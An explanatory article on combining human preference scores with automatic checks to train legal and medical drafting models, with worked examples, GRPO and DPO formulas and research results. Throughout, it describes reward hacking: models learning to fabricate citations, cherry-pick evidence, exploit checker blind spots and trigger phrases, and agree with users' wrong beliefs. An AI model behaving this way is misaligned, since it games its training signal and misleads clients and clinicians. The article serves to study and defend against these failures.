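# Combining human preference scores with automatic checks to train legal and medical drafting tools

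## Legal and medical drafts, preference scores and automatic checks

Language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large collections of it, can draft court filings, contracts, clinical notes and consent forms. Developers shape how a model writes by training it on a reward, a number that a scoring procedure assigns to each draft. Training makes the model more likely to produce drafts that score high. For legal and medical documents, the reward can combine a learned score for what human readers prefer with automatic checks that the cited cases exist, figures match the record they came from, and required clauses are present. A reward that uses both is a mixed reward.

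Combining human preference scores with automatic checks is useful because they catch different faults. Readers notice whether a document is clear and well organised, which a program cannot look up in a database, but they seldom verify every citation. A program can verify thousands of citations, but a motion can be badly written even if all its citations are genuine.

### A motion and a discharge summary

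Two hypothetical documents show the limits of automatic checks. In the first, a lawyer asks for a motion to dismiss a contract claim because the claimant sued too late. The draft cites five cases. A program can look up each one in a case-law database to check that it exists, that the name, court and year match, and that any quoted sentence appears in the opinion. It can also check that the motion has the parts the court's rules require, such as a signature block. It is harder to check whether a case supports the sentence that cites it, because a person or a model has to read the opinion. Whether the argument is sound depends on questions that no database can answer, such as whether the time limit started to run when the defect appeared or when the claimant noticed it, and whether a sixth case, which the draft omits, defeats the motion.

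The second document is a discharge summary, which a hospital sends to a patient's own doctor when the patient goes home. The patient is 78 and came in with heart failure. The draft lists furosemide, a diuretic, at 40 mg once a day, a potassium level of 3.4 mmol/L and a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. A program can compare the dose with the medication record and the two values with the laboratory system, so it can catch a dose mistakenly written as 400 mg. It can also confirm that the summary has sections on allergies and follow-up. But the plan can be wrong even if every figure matches the record. The program has no record to check for whether the plan suits this patient, who lives alone and whose potassium has fallen all week, or whether her next blood test should be in one week instead of four.

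### Scores that predict preference

A preference model, which much of the literature calls a reward model, predicts which of two texts people would prefer. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person picks. They then train a language model to output a single score per text, so that the picked answers score above the rejected ones. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, sets out. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of drafts A and B, then

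P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose motion A scores 1.8 and motion B scores 0.7. The difference is 1.1 and e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the model predicts that about 1/(1 + 0.33), or three in four, readers would pick A. If a reader picks A, the training penalty is small (−ln 0.75, or 0.29) and training changes the scores only slightly. If the reader picks B, the penalty is larger (−ln 0.25, or 1.39) and training reduces the difference between the scores.

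Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, since the formula uses only the difference between them. A score therefore has no natural zero that separates acceptable drafts from unacceptable ones. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one in the pair. If both motions in a pair cite a case that does not exist, the reader still picks one, and training still raises its score.

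A reader with ten minutes to compare two motions can judge their structure and tone, but will probably not open a case-law database, so the scores reflect what is easy to notice in that time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how often preference models disagree with people about such features. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while holding the rest as steady as they could. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. Averaged over the five features, the preference models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon and for vagueness they did so more than half the time. The questions were general and scientific, not requests for legal or clinical documents, but misjudging jargon and vagueness is a particular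 problem in fields where technical vocabulary is normal and a vague sentence is hard to refute.

Annotators' preference for these features was often mild. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time; when only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) and clearly positively with the choices of a trained preference model (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnified small regularities in the data.

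Preference models can also favor confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A clinician needs the word "possible" in "possible pneumonia, culture pending", but a reward with this bias would train the drafting model to leave it out.

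Preference models can be biased towards longer or shorter answers, so a developer has to measure the bias of the particular model in use. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference data. In tests by Fein and colleagues, an older model did reward padding. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the data to counter this, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a correct one of nearly 500 words.

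*Reward Bias Substitution* also cites the finding most relevant to legal drafting. Models trained on human preferences learned to support incorrect answers with more convincing fabricated or cherry-picked evidence, which raised human approval while correctness barely changed. In a motion, the fabricated evidence would be a citation to a case that does not exist.

### Fixed rules, lookups and LLM judges

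An automatic check tests one property of a draft without a human. It can use a fixed rule, a database lookup or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score a draft or to decide whether a source supports a statement. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that uses all three methods and adds their results to a preference score.

For requirements on form, such as a maximum length, their system generates a short Python script that returns 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it does not. A fixed rule like this gives the same result every time, and anyone can read it. But it checks only the literal condition, so a rule that searches a discharge summary for the heading "Follow-up" passes a summary with nothing under that heading.

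A lookup compares something in the draft with an outside record, such as a citation with a case-law database or a potassium value with the laboratory system. Its reliability depends on the record and on how well the query finds the right entry. When Peng and colleagues had their system compare the facts in two answers using web search instead of the language model's own knowledge, accuracy fell on both factual benchmarks, from 68.2% to 60.7% on one of them. They suggest that irrelevant search results may be the cause. The result should not carry over directly to citation lookups, because a volume and page number make a much more precise query than an open web search. It does apply to looser questions, such as whether any court has rejected a given argument.

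There are many properties that neither method can check. Determining whether an opinion supports the proposition in the motion, or whether a sentence in a clinical note follows from what the patient said, requires reading the text, so developers use an LLM judge. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to split each clinical note into single statements and compare them with the conversation between doctor and patient. They measured claim precision, the share of the note's statements that the conversation supports, and claim recall, the share of the relevant facts in the conversation that the note contains. They describe the resulting reward as deterministic, but the verdicts come from a language model, and a judge that misreads a negated symptom may well repeat the error on every run.

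In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o as a judge identified the better of two chat answers in 71.4% of ordinary cases and 27.9% of a harder set, where guessing would be right about half the time. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest plain judge they tried, scored 83.7% and 50.1%. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones should do better. But judges also share some of the preference model's weaknesses. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges chose the more flattering version of an answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people. So an LLM judge can accept a defective draft, which is called a false pass, for the same stylistic reasons that led the preference model to overrate it.

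### From a reward to a better draft

Once every draft has a reward, developers can use the number in several ways. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i, the quantity that decides how strongly training reinforces it, is

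advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the drafting model writes four versions of the motion, with rewards 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4, the standard deviation is about 1.41, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the fourth version more likely and the first less likely. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 answers per question. Jhaveri and colleagues used three notes per conversation and subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

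The formula compares drafts only within their group, so if all four motions contain a fabricated case, the one with the highest reward still gets a positive advantage. In this basic form, the formula also gives every word of a draft the same advantage. If the fourth motion gets the highest reward for its clear prose despite one invented citation, training reinforces the citation along with the prose.

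Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reinforcement loop and trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse text. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, p₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting version, and β sets how strongly the pairs pull the model away from that reference. The shape is that of Bradley-Terry, with the change in log-probability in place of the score. A mixed reward enters DPO only when it decides which text counts as better, so its margin is lost: a draft that wins on a slightly smoother opening and a draft that wins because its rival misstates a dose look alike to the formula.

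Best-of-n involves no further training, so the model itself does not change, as Lambert stresses. The model writes n drafts, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The drawback is having to generate all n for every document. Peng and colleagues used the same combined reward to pick the best of 32 answers and to label pairs for DPO.

All of these methods train a model to increase whatever the reward measures, even where the reward is wrong. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what its designers wanted it to measure, or while making that worse. For example, a drafting model might learn to cite the same few real but irrelevant cases in every motion because an automatic check confirms only that the cases exist.

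Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which slows this process. How they weight or order the preference score and the checks also matters, and the theory of combining the two signals covers that choice.

### Checks in training and checks before release

The same check can run during training or on a finished document before it leaves the office, and the two uses protect different people.

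Training with an automatic check over thousands of prompts makes fabricated citations rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that any single draft is free of them. Suppose training cuts the share of fabricated citations from 4% to 1%. If errors are independent, the share of five-citation motions with at least one fabrication falls from about 18% to about 5%. This is a real gain for a firm that files hundreds of motions, but about one in twenty of those motions would still put a client at risk.

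A check before release protects the client whose document is being drafted. It looks up the citations in a motion or the doses in a discharge summary. If any fail, the draft goes back for rewriting or on to the lawyer or clinician, who is responsible for the document either way. The check doesn't train the model, which may make the same mistake the next day. Best-of-n also works on the document at hand, but on its own it returns the highest-scoring draft even when all n are defective, whereas a release check can reject them all.

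A check used to train a drafting model becomes less reliable for testing that model at release. Training pushes the model towards whatever the check accepts, including drafts it passes wrongly, so the errors that survive will tend to be those the check cannot detect. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that shows this effect with preference models. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, built one preference model from each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that preference model stopped carrying over to the other. A developer who keeps one check out of training, such as a different LLM judge or a second database, can still test the drafting model at release with a check it has not been trained to pass.

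## Ways to combine the two signals, worked through in theory

A mixed reward must combine one preference score and several check results into a single number or ordering. Developers use four main rules, which differ in how many faults good writing can make up for. Below, p is a draft's preference score, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the results of its automatic checks, each between 0 (everything fails) and 1 (everything passes).

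### The four rules

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

r = λ·p + Σ wᵢ·aᵢ

Here λ is the weight of the preference score and wᵢ is the weight of check i. Peng and colleagues used this rule with every weight set to 1. Under a weighted sum, good style can make up for any fault. If a fabricated citation lowers a₁ by 0.2, the draft's total falls by 0.2·w₁. If better prose adds more than that to the total, the draft still scores higher than a plainer one without the fabrication.

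A gate rules out this exchange:

r = p if every check passes, and r = g otherwise

where g is a fixed low value. Style cannot rescue a draft that fails, but it decides everything among the drafts that pass. The value g has to lie below any score that a passing draft might get. Because preference scores have no natural zero, a developer can't simply pick 0. A sound but clumsy draft with a score of −0.8 would then rank below a failure. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a related device that they call conditioning, in which one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold and is 0 otherwise.

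The third rule ranks drafts by their check results and uses preference only to break ties, so style can't lift a draft above one with better check results. Draft x ranks above draft y if a(x) > a(y), or if a(x) = a(y) and p(x) > p(y). *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) uses a version with three levels, which places correct answers above incorrect ones, then shorter answers above longer ones in coarse bins, and follows the preference model's order only within a bin. If training then uses only the ranks, as in *GOPO* (2026), a draft whose preference score is ahead by 0.01 gains as much as one ahead by 3. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) keeps more information about the size of a lead by confining preference scores within groups that the checks define. Its stated limitations include that an unreliable check makes the groups wrong and that training can still exploit any bias left in the preference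 scores.

The fourth rule maximises preference subject to a minimum pass rate:

maximise E[p] subject to E[aᵢ] ≥ cᵢ for every check i

E is the average over drafts and cᵢ is the required rate. The usual way to solve such a problem is a Lagrangian, which replaces each requirement with a penalty whose strength μᵢ adjusts itself during training:

maximise E[p] + Σ μᵢ·(E[aᵢ] − cᵢ), with μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ + η·(cᵢ − E[aᵢ])) after each batch

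*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out this procedure for GRPO, with every penalty strength μᵢ starting at zero. Suppose the target for citations is 0.98, the batch average is 0.90 and the step size η is 0.5. The penalty strength then rises by 0.04 per batch, reaching 2 after 50 such batches. If the average later reaches 0.99, the strength falls by 0.005 per batch. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of update. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots the multiplier during a real training run, where it rose while the model exceeded its limit on harmful output and fell once the model met the limit.

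At any given moment this rule is a weighted sum, so while μᵢ is low, a stylish draft that fails a check can still score higher than one that passes. The requirement also applies only to the average. A required pass rate of 98% allows one draft in fifty to fail, and the reward is highest if those failures fall where they improve the preference score most, perhaps in motions for which genuine authority is hard to find. That may be tolerable for a missing heading, which a reviewer can add in a minute, but it is poorly suited to fabricated citations.

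### Putting the scores on one scale

The weights mean little unless the scores have comparable spreads. Two preference models could rank every set of motions identically, yet one might give scores between −2 and 2 and the other between −20 and 20. A citation check with weight 1 would have some influence when added to the first model's scores and almost none when added to the second's. GRPO does not correct this, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation only after the scores are added together. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to convert written music into programs, points out that the component with the highest variance can then dominate the advantage, even if the developer gave other components substantial weight.

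Liu and colleagues fix this by computing a GRPO advantage for each component separately, adding these up with the chosen weights, and rescaling the totals across the whole batch. They also show that summing first loses information even when the scales already match. Suppose there are two drafts and two pass/fail checks. If one draft passes both checks and the other passes neither, GRPO on the sum gives advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, and it gives the same values if the better draft passes only one check. Normalising each component first gives ±1.41 in the first case and ±0.71 in the second.

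Normalising also magnifies trivial differences. If the preference scores of four motions differ by hundredths of a point, the normalised scores spread as widely as if the original scores had differed by whole points. If only one of the four has bad citations, its normalised score on that check is −1.73 whether one citation in fifty is bad or all of them are.

Even on a common scale, a weight may not have the intended effect if one target is much easier to reach than the other. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and one for short ones. Halving the weight on length barely changed how many answers ran too long. But conditioning the length reward on a correct answer raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, and raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Legal drafting has a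 similar imbalance, since including a required clause is far easier than finding five genuine cases that support the argument.

### Four drafts of one motion

Suppose the drafting model writes four versions of a motion that should cite authority and contain four required clauses. Each check's score is the share of items that pass, and for now a draft without citations passes the citation check.

| Draft | Preference | Citations | Clauses | Sum with equal weights |
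|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | one of five fabricated (0.8) | all four (1) | 3.3 |
| B | +0.6 | all sound (1) | one of four missing (0.75) | 2.35 |
| C | +0.2 | all sound (1) | all four (1) | 2.2 |
| D | −0.8 | none in the draft (1) | all four (1) | 1.2 |

With equal weights, draft A, which contains the fabricated case, scores highest. The GRPO advantages are +1.39 for A, +0.12 for B, −0.08 for C and −1.43 for D, so training makes C slightly less likely, even though it is the only draft with sound citations and every clause.

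A heavier citation weight w can reverse the order of A and C. C beats A when

0.2 + w + 1 > 1.5 + 0.8w + 1

which gives w > 6.5. Even then B, with its missing clause, stays 0.15 points ahead of C until the clause weight exceeds 1.6. The figure of 6.5 also holds only for motions with five citations. If A had one fabricated citation among twenty, the fabrication would lower its check result by just 0.05, and the weight would have to exceed 26. A check that reports a share makes each fabrication cheaper as the number of genuine citations grows. If the check gave 0 for any fabricated citation, the threshold would be 1.3 however many citations the motion had.

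With a gate that gives failures −2, A and B both fail, C keeps its 0.2 and D keeps its −0.8. The mean is −1.15 and the standard deviation is 0.92, so C gets the highest advantage, +1.47, but D also gets +0.38. (Liu and colleagues divide by the sample standard deviation, which would make D's advantage +0.33.) D is the worst-written of the four and cites nothing, yet training reinforces it because it scores above the group's average. Over many prompts, this teaches the drafting model to leave citations out.

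Citing nothing can even become the best policy under this gate. Suppose a draft with citations earns 0.2 if it passes and −2 if it fails, and that it fails with probability x. Its expected reward is 0.2 − 2.2x, which drops below D's certain −0.8 once x exceeds about 0.45. With five citations, x reaches that level when roughly 11% of the model's citations are fabricated.

The fix is to require citations where the task needs them, so that a motion without authority fails the check but a consent form without case law passes. D then also gets −2, which raises C's advantage to +1.73 and gives the other three −0.58 each. Requiring only a minimum number of citations would leave a smaller loophole, since a single real but irrelevant case would satisfy it. A stricter check would require authority for each legal proposition, but an LLM judge or a lawyer would have to decide whether a draft meets it.

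| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | +1.39 | +0.12 | −0.08 | −1.43 |
| Each part normalised first, equal weights | +0.21 | −0.88 | +0.94 | −0.27 |
| Gate at −2 | −0.92 | −0.92 | +1.47 | +0.38 |
| Gate at −2, citations required | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Pass/fail ranking, citations required | +0.45 | −0.45 | +1.34 | −1.34 |

Normalising first puts C on top without changing the weights, though A still gets a positive advantage. The row leaves out the final rescaling across the batch. Ranking also puts C first, but A comes second because preference breaks the tie among the three failures. A developer who wants fabrication ranked last has to put it in a lower tier than a missing clause.

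The gate gives no training signal when every draft in a group fails, because all four rewards are −2 and every advantage is zero. If one draft in ten passes, this happens in about 66% of groups of four, but in only about 0.1% of groups of 64. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty automatic checks, explains that some training methods filter out such groups. That avoids wasted computation, but the model still learns nothing from those prompts. A weighted sum would at least favour a draft with one fabricated case over an equally well-written draft with four, so a developer could start with a sum and switch to a gate once enough drafts pass. Ranking does produce a signal in an all-failing group, but if all four drafts fail in the same way, the signal reflects only style, and the most polished fabrication gets the largest advantage.

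### Why rare errors grow

The four-draft example covers a single update. Over a whole training run, even an error that is very rare at the start can end up in most drafts, and a short derivation shows why.

The derivation includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let π(x) be the probability that the starting model writes draft x, and f(x) the reward of that draft. Training then looks for the new probabilities q(x) that maximise

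Σ q(x)·f(x) − (1/β)·Σ q(x)·log( q(x)/π(x) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. A larger β means a weaker penalty and so more pressure to raise the reward. (In the DPO loss, β is the weight of the penalty itself, which is the reciprocal of the β here.)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one draft to another can't improve the total. This requires f(x) − (1/β)·log(q(x)/π(x)) to have the same value for every draft. Solving for q, and writing the solution as π_f, gives

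π_f(x) ∝ π(x)·e^(β·f(x))

where ∝ means that a common factor scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, start from the same formula and note that it describes the ideal end point of both DPO and the usual reinforcement methods with such a penalty.

One extra point of reward therefore multiplies a draft's odds against its rivals by e^β, which is about 148 when β = 5. Suppose 2% of the starting model's motions contain a persuasive fabricated citation, and readers' liking for it earns those motions 1 point more than the others. After training their share is

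0.02·148 / (0.02·148 + 0.98) ≈ 0.75

The error now appears in three out of four motions, up from one in fifty. The reward would have looked accurate in a test before training, because it scored only 2% of the drafts incorrectly.

Dandapanthula and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen3.8-27B's answer probabilities on trivia questions where the user had first stated a wrong belief. The model initially agreed with the user's wrong answer in 3.1% of cases. With β = 4 and an LLM judge that favoured agreement, the formula raised that rate to 37.7%.

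### Random misses and blind spots

If we add an automatic check that catches 90% of the fabricated citations and subtracts 2 points for each one it catches, the effect depends on which 10% it misses.

If the misses are random, every motion with a fabricated citation risks the penalty, and its average reward is 1 − 0.9·2 = −0.8. Training then reduces the share of such motions from 2% to 0.02·e^(−4) / (0.02·e^(−4) + 0.98), or about 0.04%.

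If the check always misses the same tenth, the fabrications split into two groups. Those it catches make up 1.8% of all drafts and now earn −1, so they all but vanish. The other 0.2% keep their extra point:

0.002·148 / (0.002·148 + 0.018·0.007 + 0.98) ≈ 0.23

So two checks with the same 90% catch rate leave fabrications in 0.04% of motions if the misses are random and 23% if the check always misses the same tenth of fabrications. A larger penalty doesn't help in the second case, because the penalty is never applied to drafts in the blind spot. Shrinking the blind spot to a hundredth of fabrications would reduce the share of motions containing one after training to about 3%. A check that caught only half the errors, but missed the rest at random, would hold that share at 2%, because the expected penalty would cancel the extra point.

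Random here means that the check might pass a given draft today and fail it tomorrow. A fixed rule or a database lookup repeats its mistakes, and an LLM judge often does too, so most misses in a real system will be closer to repeatable than random. For example, a citation checker might pass any unpublished opinion because its database doesn't cover them, and training would then favour drafts that cite fabricated unpublished opinions. Reviewing a sample of drafts before training is unlikely to expose the problem. If the checker would wrongly pass 0.2% of drafts for this reason, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 82% of the time.

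### Where real training differs

The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact maximum, that each draft's probability can change without affecting any other's, that all errors receive the same bonus and that drafts are otherwise equal. In practice, training stops early, often runs with a weak drift penalty or none, and changes parameters that affect every prompt at once. The percentages therefore illustrate a mechanism and can't serve as forecasts.

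The formula also implies that drafts with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) stress in *Wrong the Same Way*. With pass/fail checks alone, a wrong draft that passes earns as much as a right one, so its share of the accepted drafts for a prompt should not change. The growth in the motion example comes from the extra point the preference score gives for persuasiveness.

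Li and colleagues then tested whether real training preserves those odds. They trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a check that accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same planted answer. Before training, about 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own planted answer, this fell to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems penalised that answer and all problems share the model's parameters. When the check accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the average ended at 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half of them finished below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, all ten finished above it.

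If this carries over to drafting, the errors most likely to spread are those that pass the check in every document, such as a stock citation that it accepts whatever the motion is about. An error that passes only in one unusual type of filing might become less common. The evidence comes from a model with about 100,000 parameters and 100 possible answers, so applying it to legal drafting is a large extrapolation.

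In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared how random and systematic errors in the checks affected larger models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, trained on arithmetic. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. The same was true of systematic false rejections, since the model learned to avoid whatever triggered them. Systematic false passes did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 85.6% accuracy with a reliable check, levelled off at 64.3% with a check that passed any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% with one that passed any answer containing "python". In the last case the model wrote code-like text and then stated an arbitrary number.

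These experiments also show where the simple formula overpredicts. Some rewarded phrases that were rare at the start and associated with worse answers became rarer during training. Egashira and colleagues generated only four answers per question, so rare patterns got little reinforcement, while the reward for correct answers discouraged them. However, a low starting error rate did not guarantee safety. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

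For purely random errors, Gupta and Joshi give a simple rule. If a check passes a share ρ⁺ of bad drafts and rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

before any division by the standard deviation. A check that passes 10% of bad drafts and rejects 15% of good ones keeps 75% of the signal. The rule has exceptions, since one 8-billion-parameter model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Nor does every systematic false pass do harm. In one of the surveyed studies, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points without lowering accuracy on new problems.

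### Published theory on over-optimised rewards

The standard early measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large preference model in place of human judgment, trained smaller preference models on its choices, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's rose and then fell. The large model's score followed d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and the constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), after which further selection makes the texts worse. The models are now old, but later theory still starts from this pattern.

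*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when stopping early or strengthening the drift penalty fails. The paper treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If very large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution) and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty still improves true quality. If they are less rare (a heavy-tailed distribution), a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift and no gain in quality.

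Suppose, for example, that one draft in a million has a reward that is 1,000 points too high. Raising the share of such drafts to 1% adds about 10 points to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, so the penalty is small. The other 99% of drafts are no better than before. The preference models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, so this is more a concern for future rewards than for existing ones. In a mixed reward, the checks lie between 0 and 1, so an error this large can only come from the preference score, which a developer can cap. A cap does not solve the ordinary problem of smaller errors, since the fabricated citations in the earlier example needed only one extra point.

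Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They say reward hacking occurs when a reward correlates with true quality on the starting model's output but loses that correlation under optimisation, leaving the trained model worse than the starting one. Their theory favours the chi-squared divergence, Σ (q(x) − π(x))²/π(x), over KL. In the one-in-a-million example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, against 0.08 for KL, so this penalty would stop the shift at once. However, it resists rare good drafts just as strongly. The protection also depends on how well the reward tracks quality at the start, which a developer can estimate only by having someone judge quality directly.

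In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) drop the assumption of a known correlation and reach a more pessimistic result. They study training on a pass/fail check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let P be the share of answers that pass, and Q the share of passing answers that are wrong. Correct answers then make up P·(1 − Q) of all answers. If P rises from 60% to 80% while Q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward rises by a third, but the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%.

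The proof shows that the training record cannot reveal which accepted drafts are wrong. Suppose two motions pass the check, but one misstates the law. The check returns the same results whichever motion is faulty, so the rewards, probabilities and updates in the record are also identical. Any adjustment based on that record that suppresses the faulty motion in one case would suppress the correct motion in the other. A drift penalty uses only the model and the check, so it cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. A preference score adds information only to the extent that readers can spot the error.

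Getting past this limit requires judgments of correctness from outside the check. Moya and colleagues call these judgments audits, and use audits of some of the accepted answers to construct a correction. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward, it makes wrong answers that the check accepts less likely and correct answers more likely. The number of audits needed depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty check with a fully reliable one on some training steps. Doing so on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the damage where accuracy had levelled off, but where accuracy had collapsed, they needed the reliable check on every second step.

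## Training experiments on general tasks

Most experiments that train a model on both preference scores and automatic checks use mathematics problems, trivia questions and instructions with countable requirements, because a program can grade the responses. Automatic checks can determine far more about the quality of these responses than about that of a legal or medical draft. For example, the final answer to a mathematics problem usually shows whether the response is right.

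### RewardAgent

Peng and colleagues published their mixed reward, RewardAgent, in February 2025. Its router, a language model, first reads the instruction and a short description of each available check, then picks the checks that apply. This saves computation and keeps irrelevant checks from adding errors.

RewardAgent's factuality check compares two answers at a time. It lists only the factual claims on which they differ, writes queries about those differences, collects evidence and gives each answer a 0 or a 1. Older tools need many queries because they split an answer into single facts and search for evidence on each. If two motions cite the same four cases and differ only in the fifth, a check like RewardAgent's would look up only the fifth. That is enough to rank the motions, but the check would miss a fabricated case that appears in both, so it couldn't be used to clear a document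 for release.

The constraint check runs one of the system's Python scripts for each countable requirement. If a script crashes, the language model receives the error message and repairs the code. The check's score is the share of requirements that the answer meets. The last component, the judger, adds the results of both checks, unweighted, to the score from a preference model, ArmoRM.

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on three sets of answer pairs. In two of them, which answer is better depends mostly on facts. The third, which the team built, has 444 pairs in which one answer meets every requirement and the other breaks at least one. With GPT-4o mini running the checks, RewardAgent had an overall accuracy of 72.5% at picking the better answer, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini alone. A version built on small open models reached 63.2%. The GPT-4o mini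 version's overall accuracy fell slightly, to 70.3%, when the factuality check used web search.

The gain came from the checking procedure, not from a second model's score. When Peng and colleagues replaced the factuality check with a single request to GPT-4o mini for a score, accuracy on one of the factual sets fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. Replacing the constraint check in the same way lowered accuracy on the third set from 75.5% to 60.4%.

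The router was a weak point, especially in the version built on small models. On the other factual set, that version scored 52.9%, below the 55.5% it reached when both checks were replaced by simple requests for a score. When the researchers chose the right check by hand, it scored 73.1%. A developer of a drafting tool can avoid most of this problem by running a fixed list of checks for each type of document, such as a motion or a discharge summary, because the document type is known in advance.

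Peng and colleagues then used the small-model version to train a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each formed a training pair. For comparison, they built a second set of pairs using only ArmoRM's scores.

| Model | TriviaQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | IFEval (countable requirements) | MT-Bench (chat quality, out of 10) |
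|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 5.2 |
| Pairs from preference scores alone | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 6.0 |
| Pairs from RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 6.1 |

Preference scores alone made the model better at chat and worse at trivia. Adding the checks prevented the loss on trivia but hardly raised the score above its starting level. In a second experiment, which used existing answers from other models, RewardAgent's pairs again gave the better TriviaQA score (55.1 against 52.5), but ArmoRM's pairs did slightly better on TruthfulQA and MT-Bench.

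Peng and colleagues acknowledge, among other limits, that 72.5% is far from a perfect reward and that they built checks for only two properties. They trained with DPO because reinforcement learning takes more compute, but DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a model little chance to find and exploit outputs that the checks wrongly accept.

### Preference scores added to checks

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes work at OpenAI on a weakness in human preference data, which is that annotators without precise safety instructions can make choices that leave a model overly cautious or judgmental. Mu and colleagues wrote rules for the behaviour they wanted, for example that a refusal should not be judgmental, and had an LLM judge apply them. The method reached an F1 score of 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. (F1 combines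 two rates, and a low value on either lowers the score.) These rules govern conduct and tone, so a check need not be limited to facts. A law firm could write a similar rule that letters to clients never promise an outcome.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, directly tests whether preference scores improve a reward that already includes an automatic check. The developers trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and rewarded correct final answers. In other runs they added a preference model's scores to the reward, and they tried six strengths of the drift penalty. The check alone gave better results on GSM8K, and adding the scores made the average over all benchmarks noisier. The developers advised leaving the scores out.

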